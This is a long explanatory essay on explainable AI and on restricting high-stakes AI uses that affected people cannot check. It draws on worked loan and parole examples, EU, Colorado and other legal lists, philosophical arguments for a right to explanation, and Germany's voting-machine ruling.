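# Restricting high-stakes AI when lay people cannot assess its explanations

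## What an AI explanation is and what it means to assess one

Banks, hospitals, courts and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis, a benefit or a prison term. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program adjusts a mathematical model using records of past cases until the model predicts outcomes well, such as which borrowers repaid. The model can perform well even when nobody can trace how it gets from a person's details to a result. Researchers have tried for decades to explain how AI systems reach their results, in a field now called explainable AI. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces this effort back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical program with its own explanation component.

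A use of AI is high-stakes if an error can seriously damage someone's health, liberty, income or rights. A deployer, such as a bank or a hospital, runs the system on other people, and an affected person is someone the system decides about. The dispute is over whether the law should bar AI from these uses when the people involved cannot check the explanations they get.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, uses a deliberately broad definition of an explanation, as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. Under this definition, a false explanation still counts as an explanation.

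### Models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives two reasons why a model may be opaque. It may be too complicated for any human to follow, as deep neural networks usually are, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, is secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow it if its owner published it.

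A person can read the actual calculation that an inherently interpretable model makes. Rudin gives the example of a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release. Its only rules are to predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and to predict no arrest for everyone else. Points scores are another common form, and doctors use hundreds of them.

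Take an invented bank that scores loan applicants this way. Everyone starts at 500. The bank adds 2 points per €1,000 of yearly income, subtracts 3 for each percentage point of debt-to-income ratio, and subtracts 60 for a missed payment in the past year. The pass mark is 430. An applicant has an income of €30,000, a ratio of 40% and one missed payment on record:

500 + (2 × 30) − (3 × 40) − 60 = 380

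The bank refuses her. She looks at the calculation, sees the missed payment, and knows that she paid every instalment on time. The entry is a clerical error. Without it her score is 440, ten points above the pass mark. She has found the mistake and shown that it decided the case, using only arithmetic and her bank statements.

Clerical errors are a realistic worry because COMPAS needs more than 130 entries per person. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all surveys will contain at least one mistake.

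The applicant still cannot tell from the formula why a missed payment should lower her score by 60 points rather than 40. To judge that, she would need data on who repays. She also has to trust that the bank uses the formula it published, although being able to reproduce her score of 380 gives her some evidence that it does.

Readability also comes in degrees. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that anyone with access can print out every number inside a neural network, which discloses the whole calculation without helping anyone understand it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of the input. Some researchers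 treated those weights as a readable record of the model's reasoning, but later work cast doubt on this.

### Explanations of models that people cannot read

The usual approach for an opaque model is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output after the model has produced it. Martens and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, since it addresses the complexity of one system by adding a second system.

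Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for the output, and the shares depend on a choice of comparison. In the readable loan score, we can compare the refused applicant with an average customer who earns €35,000, has a 35% ratio and has missed no payments. That customer scores 465, which is 85 points more. The missed payment accounts for 60 points of the gap, the ratio for 15 and the income for 10, so the missed payment looks like the main reason. We can also, just as correctly, read the deductions directly from the score without a comparison. The ratio then becomes the main reason, because it takes 120 points off her score, twice as many as the missed payment.

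Explaining a complicated model involves more choices. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, compares a case with a reference population, while LIME, another method, examines how the output changes close to the case. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that there is no mathematically unique way to divide credit for a complicated function's output among its inputs.

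A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They gave it a fixed form: the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and it would have returned score *p′* if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the change is as small as possible. This kind of explanation appeals because a bank can offer it without revealing its model, and the customer learns something to act on.

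Here too there is more than one right answer. If the missed payment stands and the debt ratio stays at 40%, the refused applicant would need an income of €55,000 to reach 430. But a pay rise also lowers the ratio. If her 40% comes from €12,000 a year in debt payments, an income of €40,000 would lower the ratio to 30% and also bring her score to 430 (500 + 80 − 90 − 60). Both counterfactuals are true, but the incomes they give differ by €15,000. Wachter and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving people several counterfactuals, including ones that change related variables together.

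Other tools study the inside of the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a method for finding patterns of activity inside Claude, the company's language model, that correspond to concepts, and for tracing how those patterns combine. Researchers can then test the account by changing the patterns. When they asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found activity for "Texas" as an intermediate step to the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for "California", the answer became "Sacramento". As of March 2025, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and people needed hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. The term "interpretability tool" covers all these methods, from attribution to the study of internals.

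### The same refusal from an opaque model

Suppose the bank now replaces its points score with an opaque model that takes in several hundred facts about each customer. Based on the model's output, the bank refuses the same applicant and gives her "missed payment" as the reason.

She can still prove that she missed no payment, and the bank may have to correct its records. But she can no longer work out how much the correction would help her, because she does not know how much the entry counted or how far she was from approval. She also cannot tell whether the missed payment led to the refusal at all, or whether the bank cited it selectively and left out other reasons. Martens and colleagues give the example of a lender that cites "employment stability" when its model does not use it. They also describe a bank that tells a customer which income and job tenure would have led to approval, but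 not that being male would have done so too.

She could ask the bank to run the model again with the record corrected. If she is approved, she learns that the entry mattered, and if she is refused again, that the stated reason was at best part of why she was refused. But she depends on the bank to run the test, and she learns nothing from it about the other several hundred inputs. Bordt and colleagues call a situation like this adversarial because a lender that expects a customer to use its explanation against it has little incentive to give a revealing one.

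### Four things a reader may do with an explanation

People often speak of "understanding" an explanation as if it were one achievement. There are at least four, and they come apart.

In the least demanding sense, assessing an explanation means understanding its words. Phillips and colleagues call an explanation "meaningful" if its intended audience understands it, but they state that this does not make it accurate.

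A reader may also be able to predict what the system will do next. Researchers call this simulatability, and *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes two ways they measure it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, and predict what happens when the input changes. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not indicate how much it helped them with the second task, so a high rating is poor evidence even that an explanation is useful in practice.

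Judging whether an explanation is true is harder. Jacovi and Goldberg separate plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its output. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust it and would do better at their task, even though every explanation was false. A milder version of this occurs in practice. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations written by language models helped people predict the models' answers to altered questions, although earlier work had cast doubt on whether such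 explanations are faithful.

A person can understand every word of an AI's explanation and still not notice that it is untrue. Anthropic's researchers had Claude add 36 and 59, then asked how it had reached 95. Claude described the method children learn at school, with the 1 carried over. But its internal activity showed that one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Any adult can follow the school method, and nothing in the wording shows that Claude did not use it.

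Sarkar (2024) points out in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a language model to explain an answer, the model generates more text without access to a record of how it produced the first answer. The title slightly overstates the problem, since Anthropic also found one case, involving a square root, where the steps Claude wrote out matched its internal activity. But someone reading the text cannot tell whether the steps match. An explanation can be assessed only if its intended reader can judge both whether it is true and whether it justifies the decision.

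Lastly, a reader may want to contest the decision. The loan applicant can dispute a false record without knowing anything about the model, but to argue that the model relied on something unlawful, she needs a true account of the model and probably a lawyer. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) argues that she may also need to know her legal rights, which few explanations mention. It cites research on US public defenders who struggled to build a case against forensic software even when they had evaluations of its performance.

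### Three kinds of lay person

A lay person lacks training in machine learning or in the field of the decision. A judge can therefore be an expert on sentencing but a lay person about a defendant's risk score. Arguments about what "lay people" can assess tend to treat three groups with different needs as one.

The untrained user, such as a loan officer or a nurse, works with the system's output and mainly needs to know when to disregard it. The danger is overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong.

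A person affected by an AI-assisted decision wants to know whether that particular decision was right and what to do about it. Mansi and colleagues point out that companies have good reason to build explanations for the professionals who use their systems, but much less reason to build them for the people those professionals make decisions about.

The voting public has to decide whether a court or a benefits office should use such a system at all, without having a case pending. An explanation of one refusal is of little help with that decision. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) reports that an engineering standard, IEEE P7001, lists the wider public separately from end users. The groups overlap, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) notes that one person can hold several roles.

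Lay people also differ in how much they can follow. *On Two XAI Cultures* (2021) describes a US lender whose compliance and legal staff had degrees and basic numeracy but no technical background. They could easily follow a single decision tree but would have needed extensive teaching to read SHAP plots. Most of them had law degrees, so an explanation they can follow may still be too hard for many borrowers. Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* goes further, arguing that nobody should expect users to determine whether a model's process is good enough, however well it is explained.

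### Forms of restriction, and four positions

"Restricting" a system can mean several things, some much milder than others. A legislature can ban a use, for example by forbidding opaque models in sentencing. It can set a condition for approval. Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, an opaque model be allowed only where no interpretable one performs equally well. It can limit the system's role, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does by barring decisions with serious effects that rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Or it can leave the system in place and require explanations on request, as Article 15 of the same regulation does by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

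People take four positions on which of these, if any, to adopt. Some would keep a system out of high-stakes use unless the public can check its explanations. Others, including Rudin, would allow only models simple enough to read, at least where such a model performs as well as an opaque one. A third group would accept opaque models if experts examine them with interpretability tools and are accountable for their findings. A fourth group would rely on test results instead of explanations, and would require evidence of how often the system is wrong and for whom.

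## Which uses are called high-stakes

All four positions apply only to high-stakes uses, so their scope depends on which uses count as high-stakes. A general definition is enough for discussion, but a bank or a hospital needs to know in advance whether a rule covers its software, so most lawmakers have written lists of these uses.

### The main lists

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties according to how risky a system is, has the most detailed list. *Annex III*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, names eight areas and the uses in each that make a system "high-risk". Credit scoring is on the list, but detecting financial fraud is exempt. Life and health insurance are the only kinds of insurance included. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this list. A program that reads medical scans usually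 qualifies as high-risk under a different rule. *High-risk AI systems*, by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that AI also counts as high-risk if it is a product that an outside body must assess before sale, or if it helps keep such a product safe. Its examples include medical devices.

Colorado has replaced its list of high-stakes uses. The state's 2024 act covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions" about loans, medical care, housing, jobs and similar matters, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The AI company xAI sued to overturn the act, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that the federal government joined the suit. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement. It takes effect in January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's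 *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes. The new text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), keeps the term "consequential decision" but names seven domains instead of eight, dropping legal services.

South Korea has a comprehensive AI statute and the United States has no federal one, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. But both countries have a category called "high-impact" AI. The American category comes from a White House budget office memorandum to federal agencies.

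| List | Whom it addresses | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Suppliers and deployers of AI in the EU | Biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services (benefits, credit, life and health insurance, emergency calls); law enforcement; migration and borders; courts and elections |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act (passed 2024) | AI businesses | Energy; drinking water; health care and medical devices; nuclear facilities; biometrics in criminal investigations; hiring and loan screening; transport; public services; pupil assessment |
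| US memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on civil rights, on access to education, housing, insurance, credit, jobs or government services, on health and safety, on critical infrastructure or on strategic assets |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 (2026) | Businesses operating in Colorado | Education; employment; housing; lending; insurance; health care; essential government services and benefits |
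| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making (2019) | Federal departments | No domains, but four impact levels that run from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones |
| AI Now Institute (2017) | Core public agencies | Criminal justice; health care; welfare; education |
| Rudin (2018) | Anyone making high-stakes decisions | Examples only: bail and parole, medicine, finance, energy reliability, air-quality warnings |

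The EU and Colorado rows reflect the 2026 changes to the law. The other rows describe each text as first issued, and later amendments may have changed some of these texts.

Every list that names domains includes health. All four official lists include employment, credit, education and public benefits. They differ more on criminal justice, which the EU covers in detail, South Korea covers only where investigators use biometrics, and Colorado does not list. Only the EU gives migration its own heading.

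Some uses are missing from a list because they fall outside its scope, not because they were judged to be low-stakes. Colorado's act regulates people doing business in the state, so it was unlikely to cover parole boards. AI Now, a research institute that studies AI's social effects, was addressing public agencies, so it had no reason to mention private lenders. The EU's list omits weapons because the AI Act exempts military systems.

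Other differences are real disagreements. The EU counts the targeting of job advertisements as high-risk, while Colorado excludes advertising. Only the EU lists elections. Colorado covers all insurance, while the EU covers only two kinds. Both leave out fraud detection, although a customer whose bank wrongly freezes her account has a serious problem. The reason seems to be secrecy rather than low stakes, since Colorado's statute also excuses companies from giving explanations that would compromise fraud prevention.

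Lawmakers also differ on how much the AI must contribute to a decision. The US memorandum requires its output to be a principal basis for the decision. Colorado now requires only that the output be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A tool that only summarises a file for a human reader falls outside the Colorado law. This distinction may be hard to maintain, because a summary that leaves out a loan applicant's proof of payment could lead to her rejection without producing a score.

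The consequences of being listed vary even more than the lists. AI Now wanted core public agencies to stop using opaque systems, and Rudin wants readable models used wherever they perform as well as opaque ones. The five official texts impose duties such as notice, documentation and human review, but none of them bars a system merely because nobody can read it.

### Grounds for calling a use high-stakes

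The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that the Commission reviews Annex III every year and may add or remove uses. Before adding one, it must weigh the criteria in Article 7 of the Act, including how severe the harm could be, how easy it would be to reverse, whether people can opt out and how much power the deployer has over them. How soon errors show is another ground for adding a use, but Article 7 does not include it.

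Two systems make useful test cases. One flags possible tumours on scans, and doctors biopsy whatever it flags. The other scores prisoners' risk of reoffending for a parole board.

Severity hardly separates diagnostic tools from criminal risk scores, since a missed tumour can kill and a wrong score can put someone in prison for years. It does separate both from a program that books appointments, which is also "medical AI". *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* defends lower-risk opaque tools that pass rigorous performance tests, and suggests that not all medical AI should count as high-stakes if the label brings a duty to explain. Labelling a whole domain high-stakes, as AI Now did with health care, also covers a good deal of harmless software.

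**Reversibility** depends more on the type of error than on the system. If the scan reader raises a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary biopsy and some bad days, but it ends there. If it misses a tumour, the delay may be fatal. A prisoner whom the board wrongly refuses may get another hearing, but he cannot get back the time in between. Reversibility is central to Canada's directive, whose levels rise as effects last longer and become harder to undo.

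**Inability to go elsewhere** does distinguish the patient from the prisoner. The patient can often get a second opinion from another radiologist, while the prisoner has only one parole board. The loan applicant falls between them. She can try other banks, but if they all buy their scores from the same supplier, the same model will score her each time.

**State power** supports the same conclusion. The parole board acts for a government that is holding the prisoner by force, whereas a patient has usually agreed to the scan. In many countries such a board must also give the prisoner reasons, whether or not it uses software. But a definition based only on state power would leave out private employers and lenders, which can damage someone's income as much as a benefits office can. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, warns that when nobody can find out why a system reached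 its result, it may be hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in a hiring decision or an application for public benefits.

The two systems differ most in **how soon errors show**. Suppose 1,000 prisoners apply for parole. Based on the scores, the board releases 400, and 100 of them commit new offences. Those 100 errors go on record. Suppose also that 300 of the 600 people it refused would have stayed out of trouble. They never get the chance to show it, so those 300 errors go unrecorded. If the board then adjusts the score using its own records, the only errors it will see are the releases that went wrong, and it will be tempted to refuse more people. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Banks have it too, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

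The scan reader has a milder version of this problem. A biopsy soon shows whether it was right to flag a scan, but doctors do not biopsy patients whose scans it clears. A missed tumour does eventually cause symptoms or appear on a later scan, so a hospital that follows its patients for a few years can count both false alarms and missed tumours. The parole board cannot count both types of error from its records.

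This last ground matters most for a dispute about explanations, because a regulator can judge a system by its results, without understanding it, if its errors are discovered. When errors stay hidden, the results are a much weaker guide, and there is more reason to have someone examine how the system reached its decision. The official lists are not organized by this distinction, so a tool that reads scans and one that scores prisoners for parole can both be listed as "high-risk".

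### Outright bans

Lawmakers sometimes go further and forbid a use, as Illinois did when it banned AI therapy in August 2025. Under its law, only licensed professionals may offer therapy to the public. They may use AI for administrative work and other support, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

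According to the European Commission, the EU bans nine practices, some of which are close to uses it permits. Emotion recognition is illegal in workplaces and schools but is classed as high-risk in most other settings. Police may not use a person's profile alone to predict that they will commit a crime. Assessments that do not rest on profiling alone are legal, but they fall under Annex III and carry duties.

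These bans apply whether or not anyone can understand the system. Illinois would forbid a therapy chatbot even if every user could follow its reasoning, yet it lets therapists write up notes with a model that nobody can interpret. Social scoring, another of the nine, would be illegal in the EU even if it used a one-page points formula. These laws show that legislatures are willing to ban a use completely, but they are not precedents for banning one because the system is opaque.

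### Chatbots that fit no single use

A list of high-stakes uses works best when a product has a single use. People can use the same general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants and to discuss a rash, and its maker may not know about either use.

The EU decides whether a system is high-risk by looking at what its provider intends it for. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, which are not binding, that intention has to be clear from everything the provider publishes, including instructions, advertising and terms of service. If those materials present a chatbot as good for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the chatbot counts as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes that use. A customer who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk may take on the provider's duties.

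Relying on intention has odd results. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* points out that the draft excludes general recommender systems that happen to recommend political content, even though the draft acknowledges that they may influence political opinions.

Colorado exempts a chatbot if it is not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions and has a usage policy that prohibits using it for them. Colorado gives the policy more weight than the EU does, but a policy alone is not enough in either place.

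Suppose a loan officer pastes the refused applicant's file into a general chatbot and asks whether she looks like a good risk. The bank has not approved this, and the chatbot's usage policy forbids it. Colorado's exemption does not apply if "a person" intends the tool for such a decision, but it is unclear whether one officer's intention is enough. In the EU, the bank might have become responsible for a high-risk system without knowing it. Neither law is likely to help the applicant, because she cannot find out that the chatbot was used.

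The lists are even less useful when people consult a chatbot themselves. Someone who asks one whether her chest pain can wait until Monday is taking a serious risk, but no bank, hospital or agency is making a decision about her. The Illinois ban has a similar gap because it targets services that offer therapy, and many people confide in chatbots that aren't sold as therapists.

### High stakes where an explanation protects nobody

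Emergency braking in a car is as high-stakes as anything on these lists. The system has a fraction of a second to act, which is too little time for a driver or pedestrian to read an explanation. Testing before sale, backup systems and recalls when a fault appears protect them. An explanation may be valuable after a crash, but its readers will be engineers and investigators.

The EU leaves car brakes mainly to its vehicle-approval rules, but Annex III contains similar cases. It lists the safety components of gas, water and electricity networks along with credit scores and asylum applications. Under the 2026 regulation, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce danger, or that would endanger people or property if it failed. This definition doesn't require a decision about a particular person. A household needs its gas valve to work, and has no decision to contest if the valve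 fails.

If a law required an explanation that lay people can assess for every use on such a list, it would require one for gas valves too, at some cost and with little benefit to anyone. The requirement makes more sense when an organisation makes a decision about a person who could contest it if she knew the reasons.

Some uses are hard to place even then. Annex III also covers systems that rank emergency calls. A caller waiting for an ambulance has no use for an explanation of her priority score. If the ambulance comes too late, her family may want to know whether the system ranked the call wrongly and why, and they may need an explanation they can check before they can hold anyone responsible.

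## The case for barring systems the public cannot check

The strictest position would keep an AI system out of high-stakes use unless the people it affects can check its explanations. A committee of the UK House of Lords recommended something close to this in 2018, and Germany's constitutional court imposed a version of it on voting machines in 2009. Several philosophers have tried to work out what would justify such a rule more generally.

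### The House of Lords recommendation

In its April 2018 report *AI in the UK*, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence concluded that it was "not acceptable to deploy" an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that this might mean delaying some uses of deep neural networks until someone found a solution. Many witnesses had suggested restricting unintelligible systems in important or safety-critical fields, and between them they named the courts, health care, loans and insurance, self-driving cars and weapons.

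In a separate recommendation about safety-critical settings, the committee wanted regulators to be able to demand more transparent kinds of AI "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". This recommendation concerned technical transparency, which lets experts see how a system works. The committee thought explanations would usually be more useful for citizens and consumers.

The requirements that an explanation be "full" and "satisfactory" conflict. A full account of a neural network would run to millions of numbers, which nobody would find satisfactory. The statistician David Spiegelhalter told the committee that people need information they can get hold of, understand to some extent and critique. The requirement to "generate" an explanation has also become easy to meet, because a language model can produce a fluent explanation for almost anything, whether or not it is true. The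 recommendation protects people only if the explanation has to be true and they have some way of finding out when it isn't.

The UK Government objected in its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee’s Report* (2018), warning that too much emphasis on transparency could deter AI development and that transparency was sometimes "prohibitively difficult" in deep learning. The health department expected many of the most important medical uses, including diagnosis, to rely on deep learning, and it feared that patients would lose access to useful care. It preferred to "mitigate or bypass the black box problem" with counterfactuals and accounts of how much weight each input carried. These are post-hoc explanations, which patients cannot check.

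The government also pointed to the Data Protection Act 2018, which requires an organisation that makes certain decisions by computer alone to tell the person affected. That person then has one month to ask the organisation to reconsider or to make a new decision with human involvement. This gives people a second decision but no explanation of what was wrong with the first. The committee had already complained that such safeguards do not apply once a human is involved. Michael Veale, a researcher at University College London, had told the committee that few highly significant decisions are fully automated.

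The recommendation never became law. The committee's chair, Lord Clement-Jones, called the government's reply a "mixed scorecard" and noted that the health department had given transparency "only qualified acceptance", according to Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament. By 2024 the government had made a milder commitment to "appropriate transparency and explainability", which two legal charities, JUSTICE and the Public Law Project (2024), welcomed in a briefing for peers. In November 2025 a minister could not tell the Lords when an AI bill might come (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025), and a peer was still asking for one the following June (Hansard, 2026).

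### The argument from self-advocacy

The committee said little about why people are owed an explanation at all. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh offers the most developed answer, in *The Right to Explanation*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A right limits what decision-makers may do. It needs to protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, to do so better than the alternatives, and to come at a tolerable cost.
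2. People have an important interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to stand up for themselves within an institution because they know its rules.
3. This interest matters most in institutions that people cannot avoid and that give some people authority over others. Such an institution is neither fair nor legitimate if the people under it cannot follow its rules or correct its mistakes.
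4. Opaque decisions threaten the interest, whether they come from software or from a bureaucracy.
5. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information, at a cost that decision-makers can bear.
6. Decision-makers in these institutions therefore owe people explanations.

Self-advocacy includes being able to have a say in the rules, to plan one's life around them, and to hold someone to account when a decision is wrong or unfair. For the loan applicant, this would mean commenting on a proposed lending rule, knowing which debts to pay off before she applies, and getting the bank to correct a payment wrongly recorded as missed.

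Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to defend the fifth premise against the objection that people could manage with evidence that something went wrong. Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red" on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and complained to the federal employment regulator. Most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father, and they could have the same evidence without recognizing it as a sign of anything objectionable, because nobody had told them why the employer thought the test was relevant.

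Vredenburgh argues that a decision-maker should state its rule, give the main reasons for it and describe what generally helps people to meet it, but need not reconstruct each decision. Her example is an Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments, which assumed that people earned their yearly income evenly through the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was out of work and rightly claimed benefits, and would send her a debt notice. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without a detailed account of their own case.

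This is a good example of what public checking can achieve, but an easy one, because the method can be explained in one sentence. Vredenburgh proposes approximating complicated models with a simpler set of rules. She acknowledges the worry that such rules will be somewhat inaccurate and may give people an illusion of understanding. Her claim that explanations of algorithms are cheap therefore looks optimistic. They are cheap to produce, but a claimant who relies on a false one will contest the wrong thing.

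Vredenburgh thinks the right to explanation sometimes rules out an opaque procedure. This happens when the stakes are high, the procedure hands out harms or entitlements, and people have no opportunity to understand how to conform to its rules. A parole score that gives a prisoner no idea what would count in his favour seems to meet this test. She would accept vaguer explanations when an institution hands out benefits such as jobs. She does not support banning complex methods everywhere, because she thinks too much would be lost, including some of the help that accurate algorithms can give in distributing things fairly.

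### Public reason, power and autonomy

Jocelyn Maclure reaches a similar conclusion from public reason, the idea that a democratic state must justify its decisions with reasons that the people subject to them can assess. Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim because an opaque model gave it a low score. The office can report the score, but the score is not a reason the claimant could weigh or dispute. On this view, the office should not base its refusal on the model.

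Some political philosophers base their argument on power. An organisation that uses software to decide who gets a loan or goes to prison has power over people's lives, and those people have no similar power over it. They argue that such power is acceptable only if its holder has the authority to use it and follows a proper procedure. An opaque system can leave the public unable to tell whether these conditions hold, so it has to take the word of the people in charge. On this view, the organisation owes an explanation to the whole political community as well as to the person the decision affects.

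A third group focuses on autonomy, or a person's ability to run her own life. Bram Vaassen argues that opaque algorithms in life-changing decisions can stop people from shaping their lives according to their own goals, because they cannot find out what caused the result and so cannot plan around it. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and Agency*, defend a right to explanation for automated decisions that people do not understand and that significantly affect their "core deliberative agency". They derive it from a general moral right to an explanation when a choice significantly affects us and we do not understand it, so it also applies to choices made by humans. Berman Chan argues that doctors who cannot explain a recommendation give less respectful care, and should rely on an opaque system only for patients in desperate straits or when they can confirm its output themselves.

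### Whether a representative can do the understanding

These arguments are often taken to support the same rule, but they differ on whether lay people have to understand anything themselves.

People can advocate for themselves without personally being able to assess a system's explanations. Vredenburgh thinks it is neither realistic nor desirable to expect people to master every institution that affects them, and wants them to have free access to experts and advocates. She cites Indiana, which automated its welfare applications. Claimants received denial notices for "failure to cooperate", which could mean a missing document or signature, and they no longer had a caseworker to call. A caseworker who knew the reason for the denial would have solved the problem. A doctor who can confirm the result and explain it to the patient would also meet the requirement in Chan's argument.

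A representative can help only if someone can understand the system. A free expert can help a claimant deal with a secret formula or a technical manual. If nobody can follow the model, the expert understands it little better than the claimant does, and can only look for patterns across many claimants' cases.

The autonomy argument requires a little more of the affected person. An adviser can work out what she should change, but she has to learn what it is, because she makes the plans. She doesn't need to know how the adviser worked it out.

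Public reason requires that people can assess the reasons for a decision, and the argument from power requires that reasonably competent citizens can tell whether the organisation is using its power properly. A justification that only specialists can assess is not a public one, and a panel of experts appointed by the organisation in charge would still leave the public having to trust that organisation. Neither argument requires everyone to follow the system's calculation. Courts and journalists could do much of the investigating for the public, provided that the public can follow what they find.

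### Germany's voting-machine judgment

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has imposed a stricter requirement than any argued for above, though only for elections. In the 2005 federal election, about two million voters in five states used voting machines made by the Dutch company Nedap. According to the court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009), the machines stored votes only in electronic memory. Voters pressed keys and saw a confirmation on a display, and the machines printed the totals after the polls closed.

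A federal technical institute had examined sample machines, and the interior ministry had approved them. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's business secrets. Two citizens challenged the election. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported that someone with a little technical knowledge and brief training could swap the memory chip in a very similar Dutch model in under five minutes, and could reprogram it to move votes from one party to another.

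The ministry replied that no election is perfectly secure and that people can tamper with paper ballots too. It said the principle of public elections did not entitle everyone to verify every technical detail.

The court ruled against the machines. From the German constitution's commitment to democracy, a republic and the rule of law, it derived a principle that elections must be public. Citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The court considered this especially important for computers because large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one change to a program can affect every vote on a machine, or on all machines that run it.

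The display and the printed totals were not enough to check the count. Suppose 1,000 people vote at a polling station, 520 for party A and 480 for party B, and the software moves 50 votes from A to B. The machine reports 470 for A and 530 for B. The total still matches the number of people who voted, so officials would not notice the change.

The court wanted citizens to be able to verify the election for themselves, and it said that official testing, seals, secure storage and criminal penalties could not make up for the lack of such a check. Even publishing the test reports and the source code would contribute little, because only specialists can evaluate them and because they concern a stage long before the vote.

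The court did not ban electronic voting. A machine could print each vote on paper for the voter to inspect before casting it, and officials could keep the slips for a recount. Voters could also mark paper ballots that a scanner then counts. In the example above, anyone who can count would find 520 slips for party A. It left open whether other technical solutions might also work.

The court allows exceptions when another constitutional interest is strong enough. It accepts postal voting, although nobody can watch a postal voter fill in a ballot, because it lets more people take part, which the constitution also protects. The court found no comparable reason for the machines. It held that speed was not a constitutional requirement, and that German officials usually had a provisional result within hours without them. The machines might prevent counting errors, but machines with a paper record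 could do that too. Ballot secrecy did not rule out such a record, because voters can check a record of their own vote without showing it to anyone.

In *Use of voting computers in 2005 Bundestag election unconstitutional* (2009), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the machines were unconstitutional because citizens could not check them, even though there was no sign of malfunction or manipulation. Given that lack of evidence, the court let the 2005 result stand, judging that the interest in keeping the elected parliament outweighed the error of using the machines.

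### How far the judgment carries beyond elections

The court required that people be able to check the result, not that anyone explain the mechanism. A voter can check a paper slip without knowing anything about the software. A machine with published code but no paper record would therefore fail, while a completely opaque machine that produced one could pass. This makes the judgment an awkward precedent for a rule about explanations, but a useful one for the broader idea that the public should be able to check.

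The paper slip works because it provides a second way to reach the right answer, and some high-stakes decisions also have one. If the law sets a benefit by formula, a claimant can recalculate it from her payslips or ask a friend to. The office could run any software, as long as it gave her the figures it used. Such a rule would have made the Australian debt notices much easier to contest.

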